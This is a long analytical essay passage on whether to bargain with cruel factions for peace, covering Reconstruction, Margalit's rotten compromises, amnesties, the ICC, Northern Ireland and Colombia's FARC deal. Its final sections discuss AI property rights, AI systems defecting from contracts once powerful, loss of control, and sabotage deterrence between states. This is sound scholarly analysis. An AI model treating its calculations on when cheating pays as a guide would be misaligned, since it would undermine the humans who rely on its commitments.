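After the American Civil War, the Union let the people who had led the rebellion return to politics. President Andrew Johnson pardoned most Confederates in 1865 and ordered the return of coastal land on which the army had settled about 40,000 freed slaves. But Congress then put the South under military rule, gave Black men the vote and barred many former Confederates from office. An amnesty in 1872 let all but a few hundred of them hold office again. Alexander Stephens, who had been vice-president of the Confederacy, returned to Congress the following year.

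The last part of the settlement followed the disputed presidential election of 1876. Democrats let the Republican Rutherford Hayes take office, and in 1877 Hayes withdrew the soldiers protecting the last Republican governments in the South. White Southerners regained control of their states, and none of those states tried to leave the Union again, so reconciliation succeeded for the two sides that had fought the war.

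Black Southerners suffered under the peace that followed the Civil War. About 180,000 Black soldiers had served the Union, but their communities had little say in the peace terms. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904, after the state adopted a new constitution. White mobs lynched more than 4,000 Black people in the South between 1877 and 1950. The South in those decades would count as at peace in Toft's data, which include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year and leave out massacres.

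The Union had other choices in how it treated the defeated South. In 1871 President Ulysses Grant suspended the right to challenge detention in nine counties of South Carolina, and federal troops arrested hundreds of members of the Ku Klux Klan. Klan violence there fell sharply. But white paramilitary groups returned to the South within a few years, as Northern voters lost interest in paying for soldiers to stop them.

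## Bargains that may be wrong even if they buy peace

White Northerners and Southerners made a lasting peace after Reconstruction largely at the expense of Black Southerners. The coalition could make a similar bargain if the Covenant promised peace in return for a province where unbelievers had no legal rights. A defender of principled exclusion would call that deal wrong even if war would do more harm.

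### Rotten compromises

In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, Margalit (2006) calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. By humiliation he means treating people as if they were not human. The Covenant's province would certainly humiliate unbelievers, and the deal that created it would be rotten if the Covenant also beat or enslaved them.

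Margalit singles out cruelty and humiliation because he thinks morality rests on the idea of a shared humanity, so a regime that systematically denies this idea attacks morality itself as well as its victims. But he thinks people may have to accept some ordinary injustice permanently for the sake of a lasting peace. In his view, the coalition could let the Covenant keep farmland it had seized unfairly, but could not hand over the people living there to be enslaved.

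A deal can also be rotten because of who signs it. Margalit thinks the Munich agreement was rotten because the other party was Hitler, who rejected the idea of a shared humanity. Margalit does not think the terms were shameful in themselves. If a democratic German statesman such as Walther Rathenau had asked for the Sudetenland in the name of self-determination, he would have been making a moral argument, even if a flawed one. According to Commonweal, Margalit considers compromise with Stalin's Soviet Union more acceptable, because that regime was cruel but did not reject the idea of a shared humanity in the same way.

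In his 2009 book, Margalit says that people must avoid rotten compromises "come what may", and that a single rotten clause ruins a whole agreement like "a cockroach in the soup" (quoted in *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise*, Philosophy Now). But in the earlier lectures he admitted that "come what may" was an overstatement, and allowed a rotten compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. This exception is large because wars against cruel groups are often extremely cruel.

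### Whether to talk to an evil opponent

Mnookin (2003), in *When Not to Negotiate*, argues for talking unless there are good reasons not to, and suggests six questions to ask before refusing. What does each side want? What will each do if there are no talks? Could any deal leave both better off than that? Would the other side keep it? What drawbacks would the talks themselves have? What do legitimacy and morality require?

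Talking can do serious harm even if no deal follows. In May 1940, with France close to defeat, Winston Churchill refused to negotiate with Mussolini and, through him, Hitler. He thought that Hitler would break any acceptable deal and that Britain had a moral duty to fight. Mnookin also stresses morale, because if the talks had failed, Churchill would have had to ask people to make enormous sacrifices after suggesting that Britain might give in.

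Mnookin thinks the United States was right to refuse to negotiate with the Taliban after the attacks of September 2001. Years of talks and sanctions had failed to make the Taliban give up Osama bin Laden, and most of the world accepted the use of force as legitimate. But he thought the United States was wrong to refuse bilateral talks with North Korea in 2003, even though the regime was brutal and had cheated on an earlier nuclear agreement. An attack on Seoul might have caused a million casualties, further isolation was unlikely to achieve much, and experts believed that inspectors could verify a freeze on future nuclear work. Talks among six countries began later that year, and North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, though we can't infer from this how an earlier bilateral deal would have fared.

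Both regimes were cruel, so the two cases differed mainly in the quality of the alternatives. In his later book, *Bargaining with the Devil*, Mnookin judges a decision by whether the person thought it through, because a wise choice can turn out badly. Smyth (2010), in *Thoughts prompted by Mnookin's Bargaining with the Devil*, points out that the dispossessed can use the same reasoning. Nelson Mandela supported violence against apartheid when he saw no peaceful way to change it, and later opened negotiations from prison. If the coalition decides after careful thought to exclude the Covenant, the Covenant may reason just as carefully and decide to fight.

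Margalit and Mnookin agree more than they first seem to, since someone can talk to a cruel regime and still reject a rotten deal. In judging the deal itself, however, Mnookin treats moral objections as one drawback among several, whereas Margalit thinks systematic cruelty can rule out a deal whatever its benefits.

### The slavery clauses of the Constitution

The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 made several concessions to slave states. States had to return people who escaped from slavery in other states. Each state's seats in the House of Representatives depended on its free population plus three-fifths of its slaves. Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia had said that their states would not join if Congress could ban the slave trade. The country's roughly 700,000 enslaved people had no say in these terms.

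The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called the arrangement "a covenant with death and an agreement with hell". Margalit is less sure. He asks what the delegates could have believed in good faith at the time, when abolition was already a real option. If they believed the union would help to preserve slavery, the compromise was rotten. If they believed it would help to end slavery, he says they had to expect that end within about one generation, because nobody may sacrifice the people alive now to give later generations a better life. He thinks the twenty-year delay on banning slave imports came close to this limit.

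That seems generous, because the twenty years applied only to importing enslaved people. The Constitution set no date for ending slavery itself, and the duty to return fugitives had no time limit. Some delegates expected slavery to fade. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut predicted that it "in time will not be a speck in our country". But by 1860 there were nearly four million enslaved Americans. Slavery ended in 1865, after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

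James Madison admitted during the convention that twenty years was long enough for the slave trade to do all the harm anyone feared from it. He later defended the clause by comparing it with the existing arrangement, under which states could import slaves forever. Mnookin's question about what happens without a deal leads to the same comparison. Without the compromise, the South might have become a separate country, where Northern voters could never have restricted slavery. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, used this argument in 1860 against abolitionists who wanted to dissolve the union. Margalit also thinks the union probably did more to undermine slavery than to maintain it.

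The union was worse than separation in some ways. A separate North would have had no duty to return people who escaped slavery, and the three-fifths rule gave slaveholders extra votes in Congress to defend it.

The import clause is the easiest of the three to defend, because Congress gained a power it had lacked and banned the trade as soon as it could. The fugitive clause is much harder to defend. It required free states to help keep people enslaved. The convention adopted it unanimously after little debate, and nobody found out whether the South would have joined without it.

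### Four reasons to refuse, and the replies

The people a bargain harms may have had no part in making it. Smyth mentions a hypothetical deal from an endnote by Mnookin, in which the Taliban guarantees American security and in return may apply strict Islamic law, including to women. The actual 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban contained no protection for women's rights, and the Taliban has since barred girls from secondary school. The best reply to this objection is that refusing a deal can hurt the same people even more, since the war may be fought in their villages. If they had a veto and still preferred the deal to the war, the objection would be much weaker. But bargainers rarely ask them, and it is easy to underestimate the suffering of people who are absent from the talks.

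Signing also makes the bargainer complicit. The coalition would be agreeing to the unbelievers' loss of rights, whereas in a war the Covenant would be responsible for its own atrocities. But a bargainer who could have prevented those atrocities also bears some responsibility. In 1944 Rudolf Kasztner, a Jewish leader in Budapest, negotiated with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann and got about 1,700 Jews out on a train, while the Nazis deported more than 400,000 others from Hungary. An Israeli judge later said that Kasztner had sold his soul to the devil, though the Supreme Court overturned most of that judgment. Mnookin holds the Nazis responsible for the slaughter. Smyth agrees, and doubts that refusing to negotiate would have saved anyone. A coalition that hands free people over to the Covenant has a much weaker excuse than Kasztner, who was trying to rescue people already in Nazi hands.

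Another worry is that a deal makes the other side look legitimate. Mnookin notes that negotiating with a group implies some acceptance of its claims, which is why Israel refused for decades to negotiate with the Palestine Liberation Organization. Governments can reduce this risk by using secret channels or mediators. American officials used to say that they would talk to anyone about the welfare of hostages but would not negotiate, because negotiating implied concessions. However, secrecy helps only during the talks, because giving a group a province with its own courts and police recognizes it publicly.

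Finally, the harm may be permanent. A war might end in five years, while a constitution could leave unbelievers without rights for centuries, and a settlement over the resources of space might last even longer. One reply is that people killed in a war cannot recover either. Another is to give the cruel arrangement an end date, which would satisfy Margalit's time limit if it came soon enough. But an end date creates a commitment problem, because the Covenant would have reason to fight before its privileges expired. Southern states, for example, began to secede in 1860 after the election of Abraham Lincoln, even though he had promised only to stop slavery from spreading.

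### Comparing the costs

If the coalition is willing to weigh cruelty against conflict, it can make a rough calculation in which a future with neither has a value of 1. A faction wants a share *s* of all resources, for uses that are *k* times as bad as ordinary uses are good. Giving it the resources lowers the future's value by *s* in lost ordinary uses and *sk* in harm, or *s*(1 + *k*) in total. Excluding it leads to a conflict with probability *q*, and the conflict destroys *L*, so exclusion lowers the expected value by *qL*.

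Suppose the faction would accept 2 per cent of resources (*s* = 0.02), the chance of conflict if it is excluded is 20 per cent (*q* = 0.2), and the loss from conflict is 0.3 (*L* = 0.3). The expected loss from exclusion is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If *k* is 1, the loss from inclusion is smaller, at 0.04. The two losses are equal when *k* is 2. If *k* is 10, the loss from inclusion is 0.22, and inclusion would be worthwhile only if the chance of conflict were above 73 per cent or the faction accepted about half of 1 per cent of resources.

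These figures assume that the share reliably buys peace. If a 10 per cent chance of the same conflict remained, the expected loss from inclusion would rise by 0.03, enough to exceed the loss from exclusion even when *k* is 1. The figures also assume that the coalition can't remove the harm by granting the resources but forbidding their cruel use.

The calculation changes more if the faction might win. Suppose it would win one conflict in five and then put all resources to its cruel uses. With *k* at 10, the average loss from a conflict would be 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.44, and the expected loss from exclusion would be 0.2 × 2.44, or about 0.49. The loss from inclusion is much smaller, at 0.22. With these numbers, if the faction's chance of winning a conflict is above 10 per cent, crueller aims strengthen the case for giving it a share. Many people would see that as a reason to distrust the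 whole method.

An absolute prohibition applies however the two totals compare. It forbids the deal when *k* is 1, even though inclusion has the lower total, and would still forbid it if the faction wanted only a thousandth of all resources. The prohibition has to restrict what the coalition itself does, so that the coalition may not agree to cruelty even to reduce the total amount of cruelty in the world. Treating cruelty as infinitely bad isn't enough, because any chance of the faction winning a war would then be infinitely bad too, and exclusion would look no better than the deal.

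Margalit's exception is less strict, but it weighs the cruelty and humiliation in a deal only against the cruelty and humiliation the deal prevents. When *k* is 1, inclusion causes harm of 0.02. Suppose a third of the loss from conflict is comparable cruelty and the rest is burnt harvests and wrecked towns. Exclusion then causes cruelty of 0.2 × 0.10, which is also 0.02. Margalit would reject the deal because it does not prevent cruelty much worse than its own, even though it does less harm overall.

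### Amnesties and renewed war

Negotiators often say that they must let war criminals go free to get peace. In *Deals with the Devil?*, Dancy (2018) tested this claim on amnesties that governments had passed during or after civil wars since 1946, using models meant to account for governments not granting amnesties at random. Dancy explains in *The Impact of Amnesties on Violence and Peace* that the data included 297 amnesties aimed at ending civil wars, of which 77 (26 per cent) explicitly protected people responsible for serious human rights violations.

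About 60 per cent of the amnesties came during the fighting. These wartime amnesties did not make wars more likely to end, and were associated with longer wars. Dancy suggests that rebels saw them as a trick or a sign of weakness. Amnesties passed after the fighting did lower the risk of renewed war, especially if they were part of a peace agreement. But those that forgave atrocities had no detectable benefit. Dancy thinks this is because fighters learn from them that they can return to war, commit more atrocities and expect another amnesty.

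This is good evidence that peace doesn't usually require immunity for the worst crimes, but weaker evidence that such immunity never helps. If the 77 amnesties followed the general pattern, only about 31 came after the fighting, a small sample for detecting a modest effect. Governments may also forgive atrocities mainly when peace is most fragile.

Sierra Leone's 1999 peace agreement gave the rebel leader Foday Sankoh a full amnesty, the rank of vice-president and control of a commission that managed the country's diamonds. His fighters had cut off the hands of many civilians. Less than a year later they took about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage, and the war ended only in 2002, after Britain sent troops. Mozambique's 1992 settlement also came with an amnesty, but it lasted about two decades.

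Prosecutions and amnesties may have different effects after a dictatorship than after a civil war. Dancy and co-authors found that in new democracies, prosecutions improved protection from abuses such as torture and killing, while amnesties improved civil and political rights.

### Leaders who fear a trial

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can prosecute leaders even if their own country has forgiven them. By 2017 it had publicly issued 39 arrest warrants or summonses, some for heads of state. Vinjamuri (2017) argues that the ICC had changed what perpetrators of atrocities expect. A leader who expects prison after a settlement may decide to keep fighting.

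Whether this happens depends on what else the leader can do. War is worth 0.20 to the strong Covenant, and three provinces are worth 0.25. Suppose its leaders would stand trial after a settlement or a defeat, but not after a victory, and that prison would reduce their payoff by *C*. A settlement is then worth 0.25 − *C* to them, and war is worth 0.20 − 0.7*C*, since they have a 70 per cent chance of losing. They fight on if *C* is more than about 0.17. A smaller punishment does not change their decision, because they would probably face it after a war as well.

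The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric compared leaders before and after 1998, when countries agreed to create the ICC and British police arrested Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet. Before then, leaders who had presided over atrocities went into exile about as often as other leaders. Afterwards they were about six times less likely to do so. Krcmaric argues that losing the option of safe exile makes such leaders fight longer, but that fear of losing it also discourages leaders from committing atrocities. This deterrent effect would be easy to overlook in a study of wars already under way.

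Charles Taylor, Liberia's president, accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003, which helped end his country's civil war. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Other leaders could reasonably conclude that a promise of asylum offers little protection. A powerful protector can still offer asylum, as Russia did when Syria's Bashar al-Assad fled there in December 2024.

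Alyssa Prorok studied pairs of governments and rebel groups in African civil conflicts from 2002 to 2013. She found that the International Criminal Court's involvement made conflicts less likely to end where leaders faced little risk of punishment at home. Leaders who already expected domestic punishment had less to lose from an international trial. The court tends to get involved in especially brutal conflicts, which might have lasted longer anyway, but the result held when Prorok tried to correct for this.

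In Uganda, the ICC issued warrants in 2005 for Joseph Kony and other commanders of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group notorious for abducting children. Peace talks began the next year, but Kony refused to sign the final agreement in 2008, and his representatives demanded an end to the warrants. The warrants may have prevented a settlement. Supporters of the court reply that they helped isolate Kony and bring his group to the talks, and that he may never have intended to sign.

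Prosecution can also make a settlement more attractive to rebels who live abroad. If foreign police might arrest them, accepting an amnesty at home may be their safest choice. France arrested the Chadian rebel leader Mahamat Nouri in 2019. Three years later, Chad's government and 42 rebel groups signed a peace agreement that included an amnesty for people accused of war crimes and crimes against humanity.

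## A share in exchange for limits on harm

The coalition could offer the Covenant three provinces on condition that unbelievers there keep their legal rights, and take something back if the Covenant breaks the condition. This conditional inclusion is an option between letting the Covenant rule a province as it likes and giving it nothing. If the Covenant complied, the condition would remove the cruelty that makes a bargain rotten in Margalit's sense.

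### The parts of a conditional deal

The two sides have to agree on what the Covenant receives, what it must stop doing, who checks compliance, what it loses after a breach, and who moves first.

The limits should be easy to check. Inspectors can find out whether unbelievers own land, testify in court and cross the border freely, but they would struggle to judge whether the Covenant respects them. The right to leave is especially useful, because people who leave can report on conditions inside. The inspectors should answer to a third party, because the Covenant would suspect the coalition's inspectors of inventing breaches, and the Covenant's own inspectors might overlook real ones.

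The Covenant would trade its artillery for the provinces the coalition holds, and whichever side hands over its part first may get nothing in return. They can reduce this risk by making the exchange in stages, so that neither gains much by stopping halfway.

### When compliance pays

Let *S* be the value of the share to the Covenant and *G* the extra it would gain by secretly breaking the limits. Inspectors catch a breach with probability π, and the Covenant then ends up with *W*. Cheating is worth *S* + *G* if nobody notices, so the Covenant complies if

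*S* > (*S* + *G*) − π(*S* + *G* − *W*).

Keeping the share honestly must be worth more than successful cheating minus the expected penalty, or equivalently, π > *G*/(*S* + *G* − *W*).

Suppose the three provinces are worth 0.25 to the Covenant and cheating would add 0.04. If inspectors catch the Covenant cheating, the coalition takes the provinces back and the Covenant goes to war, which is worth 0.20 to it. Being caught therefore reduces its payoff by 0.29 − 0.20 = 0.09, so inspectors must catch at least 0.04/0.09, or about 44 per cent, of breaches to deter cheating.

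But the coalition might not carry out the penalty. War would leave it with 0.60, while overlooking the breach would leave it with 0.75, minus whatever it loses from the harm to unbelievers. If the Covenant expects the coalition to act on only half the breaches found, inspectors would have to find 89 per cent of all breaches to deter it.

A fine would work better. The coalition could stop the breach and withhold revenue worth 0.05, which would leave the Covenant with 0.20. The fine would deter cheating as strongly as war would, and the coalition would gain from imposing it.

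Disarmament allows much larger penalties. If the Covenant has given up its artillery and war is worth only 0.05 to it, the penalty can be as high as 0.24, and catching 17 per cent of breaches is enough to deter them. But the coalition could then cut the Covenant's share to 0.05 without provoking a war, even if the Covenant had kept the agreement. The Covenant therefore has good reason to keep its weapons until it has received most of what the coalition promised.

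### Weapons and talks in Northern Ireland

In Northern Ireland, a dispute over disarmament delayed all-party talks. The Provisional IRA, which had fought for decades to end British rule, declared a ceasefire in August 1994. The main loyalist armed groups, which wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, followed in October. Sinn Féin, the party allied with the IRA, expected to join talks, but the British government and unionist parties wanted the IRA to give up some weapons first.

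The British and Irish governments asked three outsiders, led by the former US senator George Mitchell, to assess the dispute. The group, called the International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996), found reasonable concerns on both sides. People who wanted the armed groups to disarm before talks feared that these groups would use force, or threaten it, to influence the talks. Their opponents replied that nobody had demanded this before the ceasefires, and that the ceasefires would not have happened if anyone had. Even the parties closest to the armed groups agreed that no group would disarm before talks began.

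The report proposed that everyone who joined the talks accept six principles, which became known as the Mitchell principles:

1. Use only democratic and peaceful means.
2. Support the total disarmament of all paramilitary groups.
3. Let an independent commission verify it.
4. Renounce force, and oppose its use by others to influence the talks.
5. Abide by any agreement, and try to change it only by peaceful means.
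6. Urge an end to "punishment" killings and beatings, and act to prevent them.

As a compromise on timing, it suggested that the groups give up some weapons during the talks. It also advised against any procedure that looked like surrender and against prosecuting anyone for possessing the weapons they handed in.

Prime Minister John Major responded by stressing elections to a negotiating body, which republicans saw as another delay. On 9 February 1996 the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London's Docklands that killed two people. The IRA had probably begun preparing the attack before the report appeared. Talks opened in June without Sinn Féin.

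After Tony Blair became prime minister in 1997, his government stopped insisting that the IRA start giving up its weapons before Sinn Féin could join the talks. The IRA renewed its ceasefire in July, and in September Sinn Féin accepted the Mitchell principles and joined. Within days the IRA said it had problems with parts of the principles and was not a participant in the talks, so Sinn Féin had accepted limits on the IRA's behalf that the IRA did not fully accept.

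In February 1998 the police blamed the IRA for two killings in Belfast, and the governments suspended Sinn Féin from the talks for 17 days. This was a very mild response to two deaths, but a permanent ban might have ended the ceasefire, so the governments would have been reluctant to impose one. A short suspension was a believable penalty, and it came when the parties were close to settling terms that Sinn Féin wanted to influence.

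The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 created a power-sharing government and committed the parties to use their influence to achieve disarmament within two years. Sinn Féin took two ministries in December 1999, before the IRA had given up any weapons. Britain suspended the government about ten weeks later because the IRA had not begun to disarm, and restored it in May after the IRA promised to put its arms beyond use. The IRA first put weapons beyond use in October 2001 and finished in September 2005. Two clergymen watched alongside an independent commission, which compared the quantities of weapons with the security forces' estimates.

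Requiring the IRA to disarm first would probably have kept Sinn Féin out of the 1998 agreement. Sharing power before disarmament also did political damage, especially to the moderate unionists who agreed to it. In 2003 they lost their lead to the Democratic Unionist Party, which had opposed the agreement and entered government with Sinn Féin only in 2007, after the IRA had disarmed. The IRA had reasons to stop fighting besides a share of power, since it had little prospect of winning after a quarter of a century. A splinter group that rejected the settlement killed 29 people in Omagh in August 1998, but the large-scale violence did not return.

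### Colombia's agreement with FARC

FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army that had fought the Colombian state since 1964, disarmed much sooner after signing. It reached a final agreement with the government in November 2016 and gave its weapons to the UN the following year. More than 13,600 fighters disarmed, according to MercoPress' *Colombia's peace deal turns ten with 36% of its commitments fulfilled* (2026).

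In return, FARC's new party received five seats in each chamber of Congress for two terms, however few votes it won. A special court also offered lighter sentences for disclosure. People who promptly admit serious crimes serve five to eight years of restricted liberty and do work that helps repair the damage. Those who admit them late spend five to eight years in prison, and those who deny them and are convicted can get 20. If a commander thinks eight years of supervised work is as bad as three years in prison, confessing is better if the chance of conviction is above 15 per cent.

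In September 2025 the court sentenced seven former FARC leaders to eight years, the maximum without prison. *Colombian FARC leaders ordered to make reparations for over 21,000 kidnappings* quotes Ingrid Betancourt, a former presidential candidate whom FARC held for more than six years, as saying she felt "outraged, humiliated, mocked". Appeal judges had to clarify a "vague" first judgment in July 2026 (Bermúdez Liévano (2026), in *Colombia*), and the leaders did not begin serving sanctions of five to eight years until that September, nearly ten years after the agreement (Canchala Gomez (2026), in *Por secuestros y otros crímenes, exsecretariado de las Farc cumplirá sanciones restaurativas*).

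Some FARC units never accepted the deal. In 2019 Iván Márquez, who had led FARC's negotiators and could have taken one of the guaranteed Senate seats, returned to war. He accused the state of betrayal, although American drug charges against a close colleague probably influenced him too.

The state broke many of its promises. By the agreement's tenth anniversary, it had fulfilled 36 per cent of its commitments, according to Kroc Institute figures reported by MercoPress. It had promised three million hectares to landless farmers within 12 years, but at the current pace this would take about 400 years. By then, 521 people who had signed up to the peace had been murdered, equal to nearly 4 per cent of the number of fighters who disarmed.

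FARC had given up its main means of punishing the state for such failures. The IRA still had its weapons while Britain released prisoners and set up the new government. Keeping weapons longer might have protected FARC's members, but it would also have given Colombia's government a reason to stop carrying out the deal, as Britain did in 2000.

FARC's party lost its guaranteed seats in 2026 and won none in March (Semana's *Se acaba Comunes* (2026)). In October it lost its legal status and state funding because it had received less than 3 per cent of the vote (Pulzo's *CNE revoca personería jurídica del partido Comunes tras no alcanzar el umbral* (2026)). The new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, calls the agreement a "mess" and has cut the special court's budget. At his government's request, and with American support, the UN mission will stop monitoring rural reform.

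Colombia's armed groups have about 29,000 members, up from 13,000 in 2022. They include former FARC units, but also a rival guerrilla army and a drug-trafficking organisation that were never part of the agreement. The state failed to take control of land that FARC left, which allowed these groups to grow. Most of the recent growth came years after the agreement, so later policies, including ceasefires that the previous president offered to several groups, may also have contributed. Most of the fighters who disarmed have stayed out of the war.

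### Elections under observation

Armed groups often get a chance to win seats rather than guaranteed ones. Sindre's *The political integration of armed groups in a changing global security landscape* reports that more than a third of the armed groups that signed peace agreements between 1975 and 2018 became political parties. These parties have been stable in El Salvador and Northern Ireland, for example, but fragile in Colombia and Sierra Leone.

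In *Bullets for Ballots*, Matanock argues that peace agreements are more likely to last if they allow rebels to contest elections, because the elections attract international organisations. These organisations can send observers, reward parties that comply and punish those that don't. In Matanock's data on 122 peace agreements from civil conflicts between 1975 and 2005, agreements with such terms were 80 per cent more likely to produce a lasting peace.

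El Salvador's left-wing rebels, the FMLN, agreed in 1992 to disarm and become a political party. In May 1993, months after they had supposedly given up their weapons, one of their secret arms stores exploded in Nicaragua. The UN secretary-general condemned the breach but argued against revoking the FMLN's status as a party. With an election less than a year away, the rebels disclosed more than a hundred other stores of weapons, and UN experts supervised their destruction. The FMLN came second in 1994 and won the presidency in 2009.

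Rebels who already want peace, or expect to win votes, are more likely to accept elections, which may explain part of the statistical link. In Angola in 1992, UNITA lost the first round and went back to war despite the presence of outside observers. Elections give a party something to lose only if it expects to gain from future ones, or if outsiders can impose a serious penalty. Sindre also notes that international peace operations have become less common and that wars now involve more armed groups and foreign sponsors, which makes such settlements harder to reach.

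### Which values can accept limits

Whether a party can accept a limit depends on why it wants to do what the limit forbids. The Covenant's bishops might deny unbelievers legal rights only because they fear that unbelievers will refuse to pay tithes. If so, the coalition could guarantee the bishops' income, and the bishops would lose little by accepting the limit.

Suppose instead that the Covenant values ruling over unbelievers for its own sake, and that this accounts for 0.10 of the 0.25 it gets from three provinces. With the limit, those provinces are worth only 0.15 to it, which is less than war. Four provinces would be worth 0.20, so slightly more than four would satisfy it, and the coalition could concede up to 0.40 of the country. But if ruling over unbelievers accounts for 0.20 of the 0.25, even all twelve provinces would be worth only 0.20 with the limit in place, so no offer from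 the coalition would satisfy the Covenant.

A party that wants cruelty for its own sake has reason to lie, because it won't get an offer if it admits this. The coalition can test the party by offering another way to achieve the purpose it claims. If the bishops turn down a secure income and still insist on controlling the courts, tithes were probably not their main concern. Many groups will have mixed motives, though, and leaders may care about different things from their followers.

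### A shared ban across the distant future

Groups that divide up the resources of space could use the same approach. Each would spend its share on what it values, and all would accept a ban on the worst acts, such as creating minds to torture. Most groups would give up very little by accepting the ban.

Carlsmith considered a related problem in a 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?* He imagined "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent that wants paperclips would agree to avoid a wasteful race, because it needs resources left over to make paperclips. A locust does not mind waste, and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. It therefore has nothing to gain from a deal to slow down, just as a sadist has nothing to gain from a ban on cruelty. An audience member suggested that everyone else could agree to allow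 any values except those of locusts. Carlsmith thought that this might help, but that other agents, such as those willing to lie or to act without reflection, could also have a competitive advantage over good ones.

Preventing locusts from arising could require limits on reproduction, space settlement or military power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of this control, but he finds it frightening because whoever enforced the limits could become a tyrant or stop all further growth and discovery. He compares this danger to Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. How much control is necessary depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. One reader of the talk estimated that there is about an 80 per cent chance that defenders have the advantage, and that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20 per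 cent of the future's expected value.

A ban on cruelty would also need extremely reliable checks. If the worst uses of resources again do 50 times as much harm as the best do good, a faction with 2 per cent of all resources could cancel about 10 per cent of the future's value by secretly putting a tenth of its share to the worst uses. A report from an inspector in the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and any punishment would take at least as long to arrive. So the parties would have to build the limits into their ships and AI systems before departure, or send enforcers with them, in which case they would also need some protection against the enforcers.

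### Contract and property rights for AI systems

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose a deal of this kind with AI systems whose goals differ from people's. They think humans and very capable AI systems would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disable or destroy the other.

Suppose two sides each get 3 if they leave each other alone. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein would change this by giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5, attacking a peaceful partner yields less than leaving it alone. They think a right not to be harmed, like the one many countries give animals, would do little to prevent conflict because it would not create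 these gains.

Trade does not guarantee peace. In the same example, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein hope to keep the peace through many small transactions over a long period, in which each side can stop dealing with a partner that cheats.

The most obvious objection is that AI systems would soon do every job better than people and end up owning nearly everything. Salib answers that trade depends on what each side gives up to do a job. For example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers and has limited computing power could maintain its own servers, but only by using an hour of computing that it values at 100. If people will do the work in exchange for a vaccine, and making the vaccine uses resources the AI values at 5, it will hire them even if they are much slower.

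Critics reply that AI systems could keep building more computers. If that lowered the value of an extra hour of computing to 4, the AI would do the maintenance itself. It might also want the land and energy that people need to live. Salib concedes there are no guarantees, but expects worthwhile trade to last longer than most people assume. People could also be rich by present standards while owning a tiny share of a vastly larger economy, as long as the AI systems respected their property.

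AI systems might also make copies of themselves, each with its own property rights. One critic suggests giving rights only to the first systems, or capping their wealth. But a cap makes the deal less attractive to the AI, and an AI could hide property behind other companies or systems.

The same critic argues that if people knew how to make an AI honour agreements, they could make it care about human welfare directly. But an AI with alien goals could still keep a contract out of self-interest, which is part of the proposal's appeal. That incentive may weaken as trade makes the AI richer and more powerful. If the AI's share is worth 0.25 and cheating would gain it 0.04, a 17 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it when it could expect only 0.05 from a fight. Once it could expect 0.25 from a fight, even certain detection would give it no reason to comply.

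## Whether overwhelming power from AI makes inclusion unnecessary

An AI system that no longer has much to lose from a fight has little reason to honour its contracts, and the same is true of a state, a company or a small group of people. Suppose the coalition builds an army of robots, and the Covenant's chance of winning a war falls to 0.1 per cent. The coalition would lose another 0.1 per cent of the stake by fighting, whatever the outcome, so it would concede at most 0.2 per cent to avoid a war. The Covenant would settle even for no share, because its reservation value is below zero. If advanced AI gives anyone this much power, the winner seems to have no strategic reason to give the losers a share.

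Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a state impose its will with negligible harm to itself. The case for conceding nothing to other parties is secure only if the advantage is overwhelming, since a coalition certain to win might still make concessions to avoid losing a city. The case also applies only once the advantage exists, and those who would lose may foresee it.

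### Sabotage before anyone has won

A side that will soon be able to take everything cannot credibly promise to share later, so its rival can count only on what it hands over now. Powell's condition for preventive war implies that a patient rival with an even chance of winning today and no chance later will fight unless war would destroy more than a third of what is at stake. A nuclear war might well destroy more than that, but an attack that only disabled the leading side's AI project would destroy far less.

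Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would interfere with a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. A state with the only superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even overcome nuclear deterrence, so Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use it peacefully. Every other country would also be in danger if the builders lost control of the AI. Rivals could interfere because the most advanced AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, and on chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

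The resulting standoff is called mutual assured AI malfunction. No state bids for dominance, because each expects rivals to respond with cyberattacks, then physical sabotage, then perhaps missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make this standoff safer by discussing what would provoke an attack, especially fully automated AI research, and by letting each other verify what they are doing.

Promising the rival a share could remove its fear of domination, but not its fear that the AI will escape control, since there might be nothing left to share if it did. Only slower or safer development would reduce that second fear.

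Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with China as the rival. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. He gives a 60 per cent chance that, if China expected this, its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that someone can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

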